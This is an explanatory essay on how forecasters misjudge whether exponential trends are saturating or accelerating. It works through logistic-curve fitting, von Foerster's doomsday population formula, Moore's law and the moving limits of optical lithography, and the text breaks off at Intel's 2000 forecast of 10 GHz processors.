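# Why forecasters inside exponential trends misjudge which stage they are in

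## What does it mean to be wrong about the stage of a growth trend?

Any forecast of a growing technology depends on a judgement about what stage its growth has reached. Many quantities, such as the number of transistors on a chip and the electricity that solar panels generate, have risen for decades by a roughly constant percentage a year. Such a rise eventually slows as it nears some limit, and occasionally it speeds up first. A forecaster in the middle of the rise has to judge from the data so far which of these comes next, and when. Forecasters have announced limits that were still far off and revolutions that did not arrive, and they have also missed limits and revolutions that were close.

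### Exponential growth and the logarithmic scale

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant percentage each period. The amount added is proportional to its current size, so when the quantity is three times as large, it grows three times as fast. The time it takes to double, called its doubling time, therefore stays the same. Dividing 70 by the percentage gives a good approximation of the doubling time. Savings that earn 7% a year, for example, double in about ten years and double again in the next ten.

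The table follows a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every two years, growing about 41% a year. The last column shows an S-curve that starts out almost the same way.

| Year | Exponential growth | Its logarithm (base 10) | S-curve with a ceiling of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.30 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.60 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.90 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 16 | 1.20 | 10.7 |
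| 10 | 32 | 1.51 | 16.0 |
| 12 | 64 | 1.81 | 21.3 |
| 14 | 128 | 2.11 | 25.6 |
| 16 | 256 | 2.41 | 28.4 |

The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power of ten that produces it, so the logarithm of 100 is 2 and the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. The values in the exponential column rise by larger and larger amounts, but their logarithms rise by the same 0.30 in every row, apart from rounding. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, equal distances up the axis represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on such a chart, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

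On a logarithmic plot, growth is faster than exponential if the line steepens and slower if it flattens. People ignore this distinction when they call anything that grows fast "exponential". MathBench's *Do ALL curves get "unbent" by taking the log?*, a University of Maryland teaching page, works through the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36. The difference between consecutive squares keeps increasing, but the ratio falls from 4 to 2.25, then 1.78, and eventually 1.44, so the squares grow more slowly than an exponential.

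### The S-curve

The standard model of growth that runs into a limit is the logistic curve, or S-curve. The physicist Theodore Modis (2012) explains in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that the rate of growth on this curve is proportional to both the growth already accomplished and the growth that remains. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply slowly at first because there are few parents, and slowly at the end because little grass is left for more rabbits.

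An S-curve rises slowly at first, steepens in the middle, then flattens just below a level called the ceiling. Growth per period is greatest in absolute terms at the inflection point, which on a logistic curve lies at half the ceiling. In the table, the S-curve reaches this point in year 10, at a value of 16. It gains 5.3 in the two years before and 5.3 in the two years after, then 4.3 and 2.8 over the following two-year periods. The pure exponential with the same beginning has already reached 32 by year 10.

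Saturation, the stage in which growth slows because the ceiling is near, arrives gradually. The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve falls from the beginning, at first too little to notice. By the inflection point, it is half its starting value. On a logarithmic chart, the S-curve therefore looks like a straight line that slowly bends towards the horizontal, and nothing marks the inflection point.

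Modis holds that every natural process that looks exponential eventually turns out to be an S-curve. Most forecasters would agree that nothing physical doubles forever. They disagree about how high the ceiling is, and a ceiling at twice today's level has very different consequences from one at a thousand times today's level. Early in the curve, it is hard to tell which ceiling applies.

### Growth that speeds up

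A trend can also grow faster than an exponential. In superexponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. Identifying it requires measuring the doubling times, because plain exponentials also bend upwards on an ordinary chart. *Jolting Technologies* (2025), a paper on acceleration in AI, adds that even increasing acceleration does not guarantee shorter doubling times. *What Next?*, a 1999 agenda for computing research, found that the amount of computing a given sum buys doubled every seven years in the era before transistors, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after 1985. These figures can be read as a single superexponential trend or, as the agenda suggests, as three exponentials in a row. On the first reading, the doubling time should keep shrinking, while on the second it stays at one year until some new technology changes it.

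In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made a famous superexponential forecast by fitting a curve to 24 historical estimates of world population. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the curve's doubling times as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. The curve reached infinity in November 2026. Actual population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out, and the birth rate has since fallen by roughly half.

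Shrinking doubling times do not always imply a date by which a quantity would become infinite. Suppose a quantity takes eight years to double, then four, then two, then one, and so on. These times add up to sixteen years, so the quantity passes every finite level before year sixteen. If the doublings instead take eight years, then a half, a third and a quarter of eight, and so on, the times still shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no such date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, draws this distinction for AI systems that help to build their successors, and shows that a common family of economic models leaves out the second case. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. A superexponential curve, like an exponential one, may fit a stretch of history well and then stop fitting.

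*Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) argues that doubling times should be used only for exponential growth, because otherwise a projection from today's doubling time is "both meaningless and misleading". This is a fair warning about projection, but measuring successive doubling times is still the simplest way to test whether growth is exponential.

Takeoff, the broader term, means the stage in which growth becomes much faster than the earlier trend, whether the doubling time keeps shrinking or drops once and then holds steady.

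### Why an exponential has no knee

According to the blog post *singularity is near* (2005), exponential curves have no "knee", though people often describe exponential growth as slow and harmless until it reaches one and shoots up. The post quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil in disputing this idea. He wrote that "beyond the knee of the curve it turns explosive and profoundly transformative".

Plotting the table's exponential column on ordinary axes shows this. On a chart that ends at year 10, the curve looks flat until about year 6 and then rises. On a chart that ends at year 20, when the quantity reaches 1,024, the value for year 10 is at 3% of the height and looks like zero, and the curve seems to bend at about year 16. The growth rate is the same throughout, but the bend always appears close to the right-hand edge, so whoever draws the chart will always conclude that the turn came just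 recently.

Real data produce the same illusion. *Halfway to the Singularity* notes that, on a linear scale, the number of computers connected to the internet seems to shoot up suddenly around 1993–94. On a logarithmic scale, the same numbers rise at nearly the same pace every year, and the only mild surprise is a slowdown in 1986. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly concluded more generally that the near-vertical part of an exponential curve appears to be happening now, no matter when you look.

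In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agrees with Kelly that an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but argues that its effects differ along the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million along an identical curve, and society changed. This is reasonable, but it defines the knee by the curve's effects instead of its shape, so somebody has to decide how much change is enough. Modis, who tries out a similar definition, calls it subjective and warns of large uncertainties.

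### Capability, cost and use

Kurzweil's example involves two quantities, the size of a network and its effect on society, and forecasts often switch from one such quantity to another. Three such quantities need to be distinguished. Capability is what a technology can do, such as how fast an aircraft can fly. Cost is the price of one unit of that capability. Use covers how many people adopt the technology, how much they do with it and how this affects society.

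Different measures of a technology's progress can be at different stages. Airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, but the number of passengers has grown more than tenfold since 1970. So by 1970, air travel had reached its ceiling in speed but was still near the start of its growth in use. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a hundred-thousandfold since 2001, while medical practice has changed far more slowly.

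Even capability may follow more than one curve. *How Amdahl's low restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* (2017) notes that the number of transistors in a single processor had stopped growing in any useful way around 2005, but the number on a chip was still doubling regularly, in line with Moore's law, as manufacturers put several processors on each chip. The research behind a technology can grow at yet another rate. According to *What Next?*, the scientific literature on computing doubled about every five years, while the hardware doubled every 18 months. Whether computing is saturating therefore depends on which quantity is meant.

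### Four ways to misjudge the stage

For a given quantity, a forecaster can be wrong about saturation or takeoff by announcing it too early or by missing it.

- Announcing saturation too early: energy agencies published one outlook after another in which yearly solar installations levelled off, and installations kept climbing.
- Missing saturation when it comes: in the 1960s aviation planners expected supersonic airliners to take over long-distance travel, just as the rise in airliner speed was ending.
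- Announcing takeoff too early: when the first draft of the human genome appeared in 2000, prominent scientists and politicians promised a transformation of medicine that proved much slower than they had suggested.
- Missing takeoff: in the autumn of 1903 well-known commentators were still dismissing powered flight, weeks before the Wright brothers flew.

One forecast can contain two of these mistakes. Von Foerster's curve showed population growth accelerating indefinitely, and it did not account for the slowdown that began in the same decade.

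### What counts as an error

A forecast can be wrong only if later data can contradict it, so it has to give a date, a level or at least a direction. Modis quotes Gordon Moore, for whom Moore's law is named, as saying that no physical thing can change exponentially forever, which no observation could refute. But Moore's estimate that the trend would end around 2015 can be checked against transistor counts. Modis's own internet forecasts can be checked too. Modis wrote that the share of Americans using the internet had reached its ceiling at 72%, and that the European Union's share would not rise much above 67%. Both have since passed 90%.

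A precise date is not enough to judge a forecast by if nobody meant it seriously. Von Foerster's paper put the end of the world on Friday, 13 November 2026, and newspapers noted that it had not happened. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way. The claim was also conditional: population would approach infinity *if* it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to intervene. So it seems unfair to score the doomsday as a failed prediction. The curve can be scored, though, because it gives a population for every year.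 The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that those figures stayed relatively accurate until about 1993. After that they rose further and further above the real population, which has passed 8 billion.

The hardest cases are scenarios, which work out what would happen under stated assumptions. The International Energy Agency (IEA), whose yearly *World Energy Outlook* is a standard reference for governments, says in *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) that none of its scenarios is a forecast. One of them, the Current Policies Scenario, rests on laws already in force and assumes that obstacles such as weak grids and scarce finance hold new technologies back. The IEA says this scenario tends to show slower adoption than in recent years. If solar power grows faster than the scenario shows after governments pass new laws, the gap reveals little about the agency's judgement of solar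 power, but if this happens under the same laws, the assumptions about the technology were wrong. When successive editions miss in the same direction, the fact that they present scenarios no longer excuses the errors.

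## Why do early data not show where growth will bend?

Early in growth, the ceiling has almost no effect on the data. A quantity that will level off at 1,000 and one that will level off at 10,000 follow nearly the same path at first, and ordinary measurement error is larger than the gap between them.

### The logistic equation

Call the quantity N, its ceiling K and its initial growth rate r. The logistic equation is

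dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

The left side is growth per unit of time. The term rN alone would produce exponential growth. The bracket, known as the damping term, is the share of the ceiling that remains. When N is at 1% of K, the quantity still grows at 99% of its initial percentage rate. For a quantity that starts at N₀, the solution is

N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1)e^(−rt))

A pure exponential with the same start and the same r would reach N₀e^(rt). The logistic curve falls short of it by the fraction

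(N/K)(1 − e^(−rt))

The fractional shortfall below the exponential is N/K, the share of the ceiling reached so far, multiplied by a factor that reaches 0.97 after five doublings of the exponential. From then on, a quantity at 3% of its ceiling is about 3% below the exponential. If each measurement may be off by 10%, nobody can detect the shortfall until the quantity reaches about a tenth of its ceiling.

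If measurements have 10% noise, the shortfall from exponential growth becomes visible only at about a tenth of the ceiling, when the inflection point is close. On a logistic curve, the ratio of growth accomplished to growth remaining, N/(K − N), rises exponentially at the rate r throughout. It is 1/9 at a tenth of the ceiling and 1 at the inflection point, which is at half the ceiling. Growing ninefold takes ln 9 / ln 2, or about 3.2, doubling times, so a technology that doubles every two years early on would give a little over six years' warning. With 1% noise, the shortfall becomes visible at 1% of the ceiling, 6.6 doubling times before the inflection point, so measurements ten times as precise add only about three and a half doubling times of warning.

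The table follows two logistic curves that start at 1 and initially double each period.

| Period | Pure exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 | 31.9 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 126 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 891 | 4,503 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 7,662 |

At period 5, the two S-curves differ by less than 3%. The lower curve is 11% below the exponential at period 7 and reaches its inflection point just before period 10. By period 15, the upper curve is almost eight times as high as the lower one.

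The 10% threshold is a rough guide. Independent errors average out, so a forecaster with hundreds of readings could detect a smaller shortfall. But the forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate r from the same readings, and a slightly lower estimate hides part of the shortfall. Real data may also be consistently too high or too low for years, for example after an agency changes how it counts, and averaging does not remove that error.

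### Fitting curves when the answer is known

Simulations can test how well curve fitting recovers a ceiling, because the true ceiling is known. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook took 16 points at random times from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. When the data stopped at or before the inflection point, the fitting program found no solution. When the data extended to 88% of the ceiling, estimates of the ceiling ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. When the data extended to 95%, the estimates ranged from 0.90 to 1.18.

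This is a harsh test of early data, since noise of 0.05 is larger than the curve until the curve reaches 5% of its ceiling. But more data do not solve the problem. A reader of Cook's post tried 10,000 early points and recovered the growth rate fairly well, but the ceiling remained uncertain. This is because doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later hardly changes the early part of the curve. Early data can therefore determine the combination of ceiling and date, but not either one separately.

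In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, the mathematician Alain Debecker and Modis (1994) ran some 35,000 fits on simulated data, varying the noise and the portion of the curve that the data covered, and tabulated the errors. Their rule of thumb, which is more encouraging than Cook's result, is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. They also found that the estimates of growth rate and ceiling move in opposite directions, so that a growth rate 10% lower could go with a ceiling up to twice as high.

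The rule is hard to apply because a forecaster must know roughly where the ceiling is to tell whether the data cover half of the curve. The simulated data also came from true logistic curves, so the 20% margin does not account for growth that follows another shape.

### Why estimated ceilings lie close to the latest observation

Fitted ceilings tend to be too low. In marketing research, where forecasters estimate how many people will eventually buy a new product, the estimate is often close to the number who have already bought it. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, investigated this pattern in the Bass model, which distinguishes people who adopt a product on their own initiative from people who imitate earlier buyers. Without the first group, the model reduces to the logistic equation.

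In a study of twelve innovations, researchers refitted a growth model as later observations came in. On average, when the observed number of adopters rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%.

The estimates drift even when the Bass model is correct. Van den Bulte and Lilien fitted the model to artificial data generated from the model itself, and the estimates drifted by about as much as they had for real markets. In conditions typical of marketing, the fit could put the ceiling 20% too low and the strength of imitation 30% too high, because the data contained too little information for the number of unknowns. The bias shrank with more data points and as the last observation came closer to the true ceiling. A technology at 1% of its ceiling is much further from it than the products in a typical marketing study, so the error could exceed 20%.

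Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, reports the same bias from more than 15,000 fits to historical data. In Modis's experience, every fitting program makes the curve flatten as early and as low as the data allow. Modis compensates by weighting the data points differently in several fits and keeping the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. Even so, a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years. Modis replied to critics that this was within the expected error, which is fair for a single forecast. But the forecast erred in the direction of the known bias, as did Modis's forecast that American internet use had peaked at 72%.

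*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) found that S-curves fitted to time series usually forecast poorly unless the data cover both sides of the inflection point. Fitted ceilings also tend to lie close to the latest observation, so someone who refits the curve every year may conclude every year that growth is about to level off. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that every exponential eventually bends, but it need not do so just when somebody analyses it.

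### The unknown form of the damping

The discussion so far assumes that the forecaster knows growth is logistic and lacks only the parameter values. Stuart Armstrong, in *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, argues that this assumption hides the main problem. A logistic curve has three unknowns, so three perfect measurements would determine it. But many other curves are S-shaped, and they differ in how strongly growth is damped at each stage. In the logistic equation, the damping is proportional to N/K. In general, it could follow any function that is small at first and approaches 1 at the ceiling. Armstrong plotted growth curves using several such functions. The curves started with the same value and slope but later diverged widely.

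Replacing N/K in the logistic equation with (N/K)^p shows how much this matters. A power p above 1 makes the damping weaker at first and more sudden later, while a power below 1 makes it stronger at first. The curve is (1 − (N/K)^p)^(1/p) times the exponential it originally followed. The table shows each curve when it has fallen 10% below that exponential, with time measured in initial doubling times.

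| Power p | Share of ceiling reached | Ceiling as a multiple of current level | Time until inflection point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.26% | 380 | 10.4 |
| 1 (logistic) | 10% | 10 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 44% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 77% | 1.3 | already passed |

A forecaster who assumes logistic growth and sees a 10% shortfall from the exponential trend will estimate the ceiling at ten times the current level. If growth follows a different curve, the true ceiling could be 380 times the current level or 1.3 times. The 3.2 doubling times of warning before the inflection point also depend on the logistic form, because when damping sets in late, growth passes that point before the shortfall rises above the noise.

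The calculation supports Armstrong and also shows that early data can reveal some bending without revealing where growth will level off. When early and late damping have different causes, Armstrong makes the stronger claim that early data provide no information about the ceiling. Technology adoption may work this way. The first buyers are enthusiasts, and if the cautious majority decide on other grounds, the enthusiasts' purchases don't indicate how many of the majority will follow. The claim is weaker for rabbits in a fenced field, where the same shortage of grass slows growth throughout and becomes more severe over time.

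The Gompertz curve, a common alternative to the logistic, is asymmetric, with its inflection point at 37% of the ceiling instead of the logistic's 50%. Its equation is dN/dt = cN ln(K/N), where c is a constant, and its percentage growth rate falls by the same proportion each period from the start. If two forecasters agree that growth has just passed its inflection point at a level of 100, the one who assumes a logistic curve expects a ceiling of 200, and the one who assumes a Gompertz curve expects 272.

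Asymmetry also complicates the finding that estimated ceilings are too low. In *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, Bemmaor and Lee (2002) used a model that includes the Bass model as a special case and found that the estimates could drift in opposite directions depending on which way the adoption curve was skewed. So a forecaster cannot correct every fitted ceiling by raising it a fixed percentage.

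### Levels, logarithms and extra parameters

The usual method of fitting a curve, least squares, minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data. Two analysts can fit the same curves to the same data and disagree about which fits better if one measures those gaps in the original units and the other in logarithms.

When a curve is fitted by least squares to growth data in their original units, the latest points dominate the fit. If a quantity doubles each period and every reading is off the curve by the same percentage, each squared error is four times the one before. The last point then accounts for three quarters of the total squared error, and the last two for 94%. If the curve is fitted to the logarithms of the data instead, a 10% error counts the same wherever it occurs.

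Suppose two curves are compared with eleven readings that double at each step, from 1 to 1,024. Curve A is 50% too high for the first five readings, exact for the next five and 2% too high for the last. Curve B is 10% too high throughout. B's squared error is 28 times A's in the original units, but A's is eight times B's when the values are converted to logarithms.

The choice between logarithms and original units depends on the noise. Logarithms suit errors proportional to the quantity, which are common in growth data, while original units suit errors of constant size, like the noise in Cook's simulation. Original units give the most weight to the points nearest the ceiling, which carry the most information about it, but one unusual final reading can then determine the result. The comparison means little unless the analyst fits and scores both curves on the same scale.

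An exponential is a logistic curve with an infinite ceiling, so a logistic can always match past data at least as well. Even when growth is truly exponential, the logistic's extra parameter, an adjustable number that sets the ceiling, can be fit to noise. When Van den Bulte and Lilien made the model more flexible for six innovations, its estimates drifted more as new data arrived.

A recent example comes from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compares four growth curves with two to four parameters each, including one with a ceiling. They fit the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's results and notes that its comparison with METR's exponential is not rigorous, because the S-curve has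 more parameters. A backtest, in which the analyst withholds the latest data and scores each curve on them, is a fairer comparison, but it can't detect a slowdown that hasn't begun.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The opposite mistake is to fit a curve that accelerates without limit. Von Foerster's 1960 paper on world population, written with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, began by considering the logistic equation. The three accepted that crowding slows the growth of fruit flies in a bottle. Humans, they argued, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming its environment. They therefore let the growth rate per person rise with population:

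dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k)

Here a and k are constants. With k close to 1, a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. The solution is a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Fitting it to their 24 estimates, they obtained

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. Each doubling takes about half of the time that remains until late 2026. The typical deviation from the data was only about 7%.

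The paper also included a kind of backtest, in which Charlemagne, using the population figures of his own time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The three wrote that forecasters in 1960 had to extrapolate only 4% beyond the last observation, counting in calendar years since the time of Christ. Measured by growth, the extrapolation was far larger, because on their own curve the two thousand years of data contained fewer than five doublings and the remaining 66 years would contain infinitely many.

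For a while the formula did well. The table compares its values with United Nations estimates, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

In *Science*, which had published the paper, James Serrin asked in 1975 whether doomsday was on target, and Umpleby reported in 1987 that world population was "still ahead of schedule". Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that this was still true in 1994, about halfway to the date. The population is now about 8.3 billion.

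These checks compared population levels, but the growth rate had stopped following the formula much earlier. The formula implies growth of 1.5% a year in 1960, 1.9% in 1975 and 2.7% in 1990. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and fell below the formula's rate around 1975. The level stayed above the curve for nearly two more decades because the population had started ahead and had grown faster than the formula in the 1960s. In 1987, the population was therefore still ahead of the formula, although its growth had stopped accelerating about twenty years before. The growth rate is a better guide than the level to whether a trend is still accelerating, because the level reflects all past growth.

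The hyperbola described a long stretch of history well. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko re-examined it with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that population entered a hyperbolic phase around 1700, which extrapolates to a doomsday in 2030. But the original doomsday paper's margin of five and a half years covered only the uncertainty within one fit. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, a doomsday around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well. Neither fit allows for a change in the relation between population and growth, as happened when people began having fewer children.

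### What can identify a ceiling

If forecasters cannot find the ceiling from growth data, they need other information. Modis trusts a logistic fit only if something is multiplying and competing for a limited resource. In an epidemic, the disease multiplies, and the limited resource is people who can still catch it. The number of people infected therefore cannot exceed the total population, however steep the early curve is.

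Knowing how a disease spreads gives a better estimate of where growth will bend. Suppose each case infects R others when everyone is susceptible. Once a share 1 − 1/R of the population is immune, each case infects only one other person on average, and the number of active infections stops growing. This share, the herd immunity threshold, is 50% for R = 2 and 67% for R = 3. Epidemiologists can estimate R early on from the growth rate and the time between one infection and the next, so early data help to find this threshold, but only because the way the disease spreads links the threshold to R.

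Armstrong uses the threshold as an estimate of the ceiling, but this is somewhat too low for an unchecked epidemic because many people are still infectious when the threshold is reached and go on to infect others. In the simplest model, the final share infected is about 80% for R = 2 and 94% for R = 3. That model assumes that people mix at random and do not change their behaviour, so for real populations the estimate needs correcting for who meets whom and how people respond to the outbreak.

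Knowing the ceiling also narrows the range of possible dates for the inflection point. Armstrong suggests extending the exponential until it hits the ceiling, then estimating how far the inflection point will lie from that date. For the four damping powers in the earlier table, it falls between half a doubling time before that date and two doubling times after it. When the ceiling was unknown, the inflection point for the same four curves could be anywhere from already past to more than ten doubling times away.

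For a technology, the counterpart of the susceptible population is a physical limit, such as the smallest switch that can work or the most energy a solar cell can extract from sunlight. Engineers can calculate such a limit for a particular design without growth data, but a different design may have a different limit.

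## Why did chip experts misplace the limits of computing?

Chipmakers have calculated such limits for half a century and have erred in both directions, even though they knew the physics well and staked billions of dollars on their forecasts. From the 1970s onwards, they repeatedly expected to become unable to print smaller circuits, but they kept doing it. Around 2000, they expected processors to reach 10 gigahertz within a decade, but no processor on sale today runs that fast.

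### Moore's two forecasts

In 1965 Gordon Moore was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which carry many electronic components on one piece of silicon. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, asked how many components a chip should carry to minimize the cost of each. Adding components spreads the chip's cost over more of them, but also makes a fatal defect more likely. The cost per component therefore falls at first and then rises. The number of components that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore expected it to keep doubling for ten years, reaching 65,000 in 1975.

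According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, this forecast rested on a line through five points from 1959 to 1964. The first point was a single transistor, so Moore extrapolated ten doublings from about six. The forecast still turned out well. By 1975 Intel, which Moore had co-founded, had a memory chip with about 32,000 components, which was half the forecast, or nine doublings instead of ten.

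Moore (1995) recalls in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* that he then asked where the growth had come from. He attributed half of the progress to larger chips and smaller components, and the other half to "cleverness", which included squeezing out the unused space between components. But Intel's new memory chip, a charge-coupled device (CCD), already packed its components side by side. Moore concluded that, with no space left to squeeze out, the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two.

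Moore got the slope about right but misdated the slowdown. His reasoning implied that growth would slow at once, but he predicted the change would come five years later because he knew Intel was developing two larger CCD memories. Intel then discovered that alpha particles from the packaging material corrupted stored data, especially in CCDs. The larger memories never went on sale, and growth slowed immediately. Moore later blamed the error on "too much information". By 1995 manufacturers were about to sell memory chips with 64 million transistors, eleven doublings in about twenty years.

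Moore found this slowdown, which was not visible in the component counts, by splitting the growth into its sources and noticing that one of them was used up.

### How light prints a circuit

Smaller components require finer printing. In optical lithography, a manufacturer coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called the resist, then projects light onto it through a patterned template called the mask. The manufacturer strips away the exposed resist, and the remaining pattern guides the next processing step. A chip may need twenty such rounds, each aligned precisely with the one before.

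Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, used interviews with more than a hundred people in the industry to study why this technology kept outliving forecasts of its end. The forecasts started from a formula for the smallest feature that a machine can print:

resolution = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k₁ is a process factor that depends on the resist, the lens and the manufacturer's control of the process. A smaller result is better. In 1977 experts assumed an aperture of 0.167 and a k₁ of 1. With the light used at the time, which had a wavelength of 436 nanometres (nm), or 0.436 micrometres (µm), these values gave a resolution of 2.6 µm. They thought that wavelengths much below 240 nm would be impractical, which put the limit of optical lithography at 1.44 µm. They expected X-rays or electron beams, whose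 wavelengths are far shorter, to take over before 1990.

A larger lens would also have improved the resolution, but it reduces the depth of focus, the distance above and below the wafer surface within which the image stays sharp:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / (numerical aperture)²

In the early 1980s chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution, to leave a margin for error. With k₁ at 1, the ratio of depth of focus to resolution is 0.5 divided by the aperture, whatever the wavelength, so a ratio of three requires an aperture of at most 0.167. The supposed limit of the lens therefore came from how much error chipmakers could tolerate.

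### Limits that moved

All the assumptions except the one about wavelength soon proved wrong. The machines of the 1970s focused light with mirrors, whose design limited the aperture to about 0.167. Machines with glass lenses appeared in 1978, and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon soon improved the lenses far beyond what Western experts had thought possible. Chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus only as large as the resolution, which allowed apertures of up to 0.5. Better resists and tighter control reduced k₁ to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories.

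| Date | Limit of optical lithography (µm) | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1977 | 1.4 | 240 nm light, aperture of 0.167, k₁ of 1 |
| Late 1980s | 0.5 | Same light and k₁, but an aperture of about 0.5 |
| 1994 | 0.2 | k₁ of about 0.5 as well |
| 1995 | 0.18 | Almost every material absorbs light of shorter wavelengths |

The first three rows come from Henderson and the last from Moore's 1995 paper. In 1994 experts expected that optical lithography would no longer be used for the most advanced chips within three or four years. But in 2006 Intel was still using 193 nm light for its upcoming 45 nm generation. The printed lines were coarser than 45 nm, since the closest were 160 nm apart from centre to centre, or about 80 nm per line. That is still eighteen times finer than the limit of 1977. The shorter wavelength accounts for a factor of only 1.2, lenses with apertures of up to 0.93 for a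 factor of 5.6, and a lower k₁ for the remaining 2.6.

Henderson argues that after years of steady work on one design, experts no longer noticed their assumptions about lenses, resists and customers, and so mistook current performance for an absolute limit. Henderson adds that if X-rays had taken over on schedule, the wavelength of light would have seemed enough to explain the switch. This account fits the evidence well, but Henderson chose the case because the technology had lasted unexpectedly long, so the case can't show how often the limits engineers predict turn out to be wrong.

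Companies that expected optical lithography to reach its limit spent heavily on X-ray lithography. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on it, and a trade magazine called it "Optical's Heir" in 1982. The first X-ray machines aimed at features of 1 to 1.5 µm, but by 1994 optical machines had improved so much that a rival had to print features of 0.1 µm to compete. X-ray masks also had to be the same size as the finished circuit, while optical masks could be five times as large, and powerful X-ray sources remained extremely expensive.

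The industry did eventually adopt short wavelengths. Moore (2003), in *Keynote Transcript*, told a conference of chip designers that the industry had renamed "soft x-ray" light "extreme ultraviolet" because X-rays had gained a bad reputation. Extreme ultraviolet machines use mirrors and a wavelength of 13.5 nm. The industry had hoped to introduce them as early as 2004, but they entered volume production only around 2019, about thirty years later than experts in 1977 had expected optics to be replaced.

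Moore also repeatedly expected chip printing to reach its limit too soon. He recalled in 2003 that he had once thought the limit was about 1 µm, because that was a couple of wavelengths of visible light. After the move to ultraviolet light, he thought it was about 0.25 µm. In the 1995 paper he wrote that he had learned not to predict an insurmountable roadblock, but then argued that conventional optics would not get past 0.18 µm because "this time" there were fundamental problems with materials. By 2003 factories were printing lines a quarter as wide as the wavelength of the light they used.

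He made a similar mistake about the insulating layer inside a transistor. Around 1968 he calculated that a layer thinner than 100 nm would be too uneven. He treated the atoms as if they landed at random, but the silicon reacts chemically with oxygen and forms an even layer. By 2003 the layer was about 2 nm thick.

### The 10-gigahertz forecast

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it takes per second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps per second. On 11 December 2000, when its fastest processor ran at 1.5 GHz, Intel announced an experimental 30-nanometer transistor. In the announcement, which Miller (2000) reposted in *Intels 30 nanometer(s) transistor*, Intel said that within "five to 10 years" it would build processors with more than 400 million transistors, running at 10 GHz on less than one volt. Bekker (2000) reported the forecast in the trade press two days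 later, in *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race*.

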